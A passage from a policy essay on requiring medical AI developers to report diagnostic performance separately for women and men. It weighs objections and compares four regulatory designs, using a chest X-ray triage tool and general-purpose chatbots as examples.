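Models also change more often than drugs do. Zolpidem is the same molecule it was in 1992, but a developer may update a model several times a year, which makes the old results by sex obsolete. A rule can tie each table of results to a version of the model and require a new table after an important update. Developers can quickly rerun the test on stored data, but if they reuse the same patients many times, they may end up choosing versions that happen to perform well on those patients. Rerunning an old test also doesn't detect what the American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) calls drift, in which a hospital's patients come to differ from those in the training data.

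Another objection is that sex may be the wrong trait to examine. In chest X-ray models, age affects performance more than sex does. Race or the scanner used may also matter more. A gap that appears to come from one trait can also come from another. Within hospitals, Lotfinia and colleagues found that 59 of the 117 models ranked patients significantly less well in some insurance groups than in others. Patients on Medicare, the US programme mainly for older people, were much older than the rest. When the researchers compared patients of similar age, none of those gaps remained significant.

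This is a good argument for also reporting results by age, but not for leaving out sex. Nearly every dataset records patients' sex, which usually divides them into two large groups, so evaluators can measure a gap by sex more precisely than a gap involving a small minority. Reporting each trait separately also avoids the tiny groups that would result from reporting every combination of traits. Two sexes, four age bands, four racial groups and two X-ray positions make 64 groups, so even a test with 640 sick patients would have an average of only ten in each.

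Compulsory comparisons would also produce false findings. The American Hospital Association counts more than 1,240 AI devices with FDA authorisation. If developers compared one measure between women and men for each device, and no device had a real gap, about 62 devices would still show a statistically significant gap at the 5% level by chance. Regulators would waste a lot of effort if they treated each of these as a defect. They could instead ask for a second test on different patients. On average, only one or two of the 62 devices would show a significant gap in the same direction again.

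Duties to report can become a formality. Kamran Abbasi, the editor of *The BMJ*, calls progress on including women in research "unacceptably slow" despite years of requirements (Abbasi, in *Under-representation of women in research*). The SABV policy is a warning for AI, because most of the NIH-funded studies that Northwestern University examined did not analyse their data by sex. A developer could meet a general duty to consider sex with a vague paragraph. It is harder to be vague when the duty is to state how many sick women the model found, though the developer can still choose an unsuitable dataset.

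The last objection is the burden on small developers. AdvaMed and another trade group, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, want the FDA to limit its AI guidance to complex models such as deep neural networks. AdvaMed repeated in 2026 that regulators should treat traditional machine learning differently. But complexity is a poor basis for deciding which models should report results by sex, because among the liver disease models, logistic regression, one of the simplest methods in use, had the largest gap in missed cases between women and men.

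In *The power—and complexity—of policy to drive advances in women's health*, Graham, Tannenbaum and colleagues (2025) respond to complaints about cost by noting that all research faces financial hurdles and that leaving out one sex also has costs. This is true, but it doesn't show that every requirement is worth the expense. A small company can easily split its existing results by sex, but requiring it to recruit hundreds more women with the disease could delay a useful product. A rule should therefore distinguish between the two requirements.

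### The NIH's three situations applied to a chest X-ray tool

The NIH policy's requirements depend on what earlier studies found, and this approach might avoid overburdening developers. For example, a developer might have a tool that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and moves suspected cases to the top of the radiologist's queue.

Suppose tests at several hospitals have found that the tool detects 90% of men's collapsed lungs but only 80% of women's. In a drug trial, strong evidence of an important difference would oblige investigators to answer a separate main question for each sex, with enough participants for each. For the tool, this would mean measuring sensitivity separately and precisely in women and men. At a sensitivity of 80%, a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires about 250 women and 250 men with collapsed lungs. This is easier for developers than for drug researchers,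 because developers can search an archive for 250 such women instead of waiting for them to fall ill.

If earlier studies strongly suggest that there is no important difference between women and men, the NIH doesn't require investigators to select participants by sex, and only encourages them to analyse the results by sex. This exemption makes less sense for the tool. If an older version worked equally well for both sexes at another hospital, that is weak evidence that the new version will do so at this one. The exemption would also save the developer very little work if the test data already include both sexes.

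Most AI tools would fall into the remaining category, in which the evidence is not strong either way. For trials in this category, the NIH requires enough women for a valid analysis but not high statistical power. This rule carries over well to AI models. The developer would publish separate results for women and men with confidence intervals, even if the test was too small to settle whether there was a gap.

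Most chest X-ray models in Boston had different false positive rates for women and men, but those gaps may be too small to matter to patients, so this finding would not automatically put the tool under the strictest requirement.

The NIH's definition of a valid analysis is the part of the trial rules that carries over least well to AI models. Its requirements for unbiased judgement of outcomes and unbiased statistics apply to an accuracy test as they stand. But the NIH also expects randomisation or something like it, and a developer who runs a model on old X-rays doesn't assign patients to anything. A rule for AI would need to require instead that the test patients represent those on whom hospitals will use the tool. It should also explicitly require that the diagnoses used to check the model be equally reliable for women and men, because a model can seem to work equally well in both when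 doctors have missed more of the women's cases.

### Four ways to write a rule

Policymakers could require a table of results, let developers explain why they have none, set a minimum standard for each sex, or make hospitals check models after installing them. The table compares these designs:

| Design | Who acts | Main cost | Objection it answers best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory results table | The developer publishes, and the regulator checks that the table is complete | Low if the data record sex and have good labels | Duties become a formality |
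| Report or justify | The developer reports or explains, and the regulator judges the explanation | Low for developers, but reviewers need time and expertise | Rules burden small developers, and other traits may matter more |
| Minimum performance in each sex | The regulator sets the standard, and the developer proves that the model meets it | High, because proof takes many sick patients | Equality can come from making one group worse off |
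| Checks by each hospital | The hospital collects results after installation | Staff time, which small hospitals may not have | Gaps depend on the hospital, and reports go out of date |

A **compulsory table** would require companies to publish results without deciding whether a model passes. A company that tested few sick women would only have to publish its figures, so the table would add little to the cost of a test. But nobody would have to act on the results. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) argues that different causes of bias need different remedies, such as more representative data, limits on where a system is used or independent testing. The table could help regulators see where to look, but they would still have to choose the remedy.

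**Report or justify.** Graham and colleagues favour flexible policies for research funding, under which applicants explain how they have accounted for sex and reviewers assess the explanation. They argue that the right approach depends on the research question. A similar policy for AI would let the maker of a prostate cancer model report no results for patients without a prostate. But the FDA's draft guidance already lets companies explain why demographic data are missing, and a lenient reviewer could accept almost any explanation. A short list of acceptable reasons would make the exception harder to abuse.

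**Minimum performance.** Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer to aim for minimum standards rather than equality. They consider measures of equality useful as warnings but dangerous when developers use them to choose models. If regulators required the invented model to find at least 85% of cases in each sex, raising the men's threshold would not help it pass, because the women's sensitivity would still be 80%. The hospital would have to lower the women's threshold instead, which would find 5 more sick women but cause about 35 more false alarms. The standard should also limit the false positive rate, because a model that flagged everyone would have a sensitivity of 100%.

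Such a standard would take a lot of work to enforce. Suppose regulators require a sensitivity of at least 80% in each sex, and a model's true sensitivity in women is 88%. To have an 80% chance of proving that the model passes, the developer would need to test it on about 175 women with the disease, and at least as many men if the model does no better for them. Regulators would also have to choose a different minimum for each disease, because missing a collapsed lung does more harm than missing a harmless cyst.

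Only hospital checks would show how a model performs on the patients it is used on. But a hospital that sees 30 women a year with the disease would need more than six years to collect the 196 required to reliably detect a gap between 80% and 90% sensitivity. The American Hospital Association argues that vendors should be responsible for monitoring their products, and warns that some rural hospitals lack the staff to do it. According to Eglovitch, the American College of Radiology complained that the FDA's draft encourages monitoring after sale but doesn't require it.

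It would be sensible for hospitals to send counts to the vendor, which would combine them across customers and report them by sex and by hospital. The chest X-ray tool would be an easy place to start because it only changes the order of the queue. A radiologist eventually reads every X-ray, including those the tool did not flag, so the hospital would get a diagnosis for every patient as part of ordinary care. With a tool that decides who gets a scan, the hospital might never learn about the cases the tool missed.

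A rule could combine these designs by requiring the table from every developer and the expensive proof only for models whose mistakes are most dangerous, since both a minimum standard and a hospital check depend on separate figures for women and men.

### General-purpose language models

A model such as GPT or Claude doesn't fit these designs as easily, because it has no single medical task and usually no decision threshold. Its answers can change with the wording of a question, and users don't always mention their sex. It is also less clear who should do the testing. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) noted that the FDA's draft guidance doesn't address how applications should differ for devices that use another company's general-purpose model.

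When a company turns such a model into a medical product, it defines a task that can be tested. The seller of a triage chatbot, for example, could report how many women and how many men with emergencies the chatbot sent to hospital, and how many of each sex it sent there unnecessarily. The seller is the obvious party to publish these results, but the company behind the underlying model may replace that model at any time, so the seller would need advance notice and a chance to repeat the test.

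Many people ask a general chatbot about their symptoms directly, without using a medical product. In that case, only the model's developer can do the testing before release. The developer could run a fixed set of cases, each in two versions that differ only in the patient's sex. With 200 cases and ten repetitions of each version, this takes 4,000 answers per model, which is few enough to collect for every release. The developer should also include versions that don't state the patient's sex, and publish how much the answers vary when the same version is repeated.

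A rule shouldn't require identical answers for women and men. The Gender Equity Policy Institute describes a patient who was short of breath because of a pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blood clot in the lung. GPT-4 ranked panic or anxiety higher as a possible diagnosis when the patient was a woman. If anxiety is a more common cause of breathlessness in women, some difference in ranking could be accurate. It is more important that the model still tells her to get urgent care.

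A minimum standard for each sex would capture this better than a rule about equality. Researchers who tested ChatGPT Health found no clear difference by gender, but it under-triaged about half of the emergencies. It might have passed a test of equal treatment, but for both sexes it would have failed to meet any reasonable minimum for emergencies. Proving that a model meets such a minimum would require cases from real women and men with known final diagnoses, and collecting those would cost far more than running the model.
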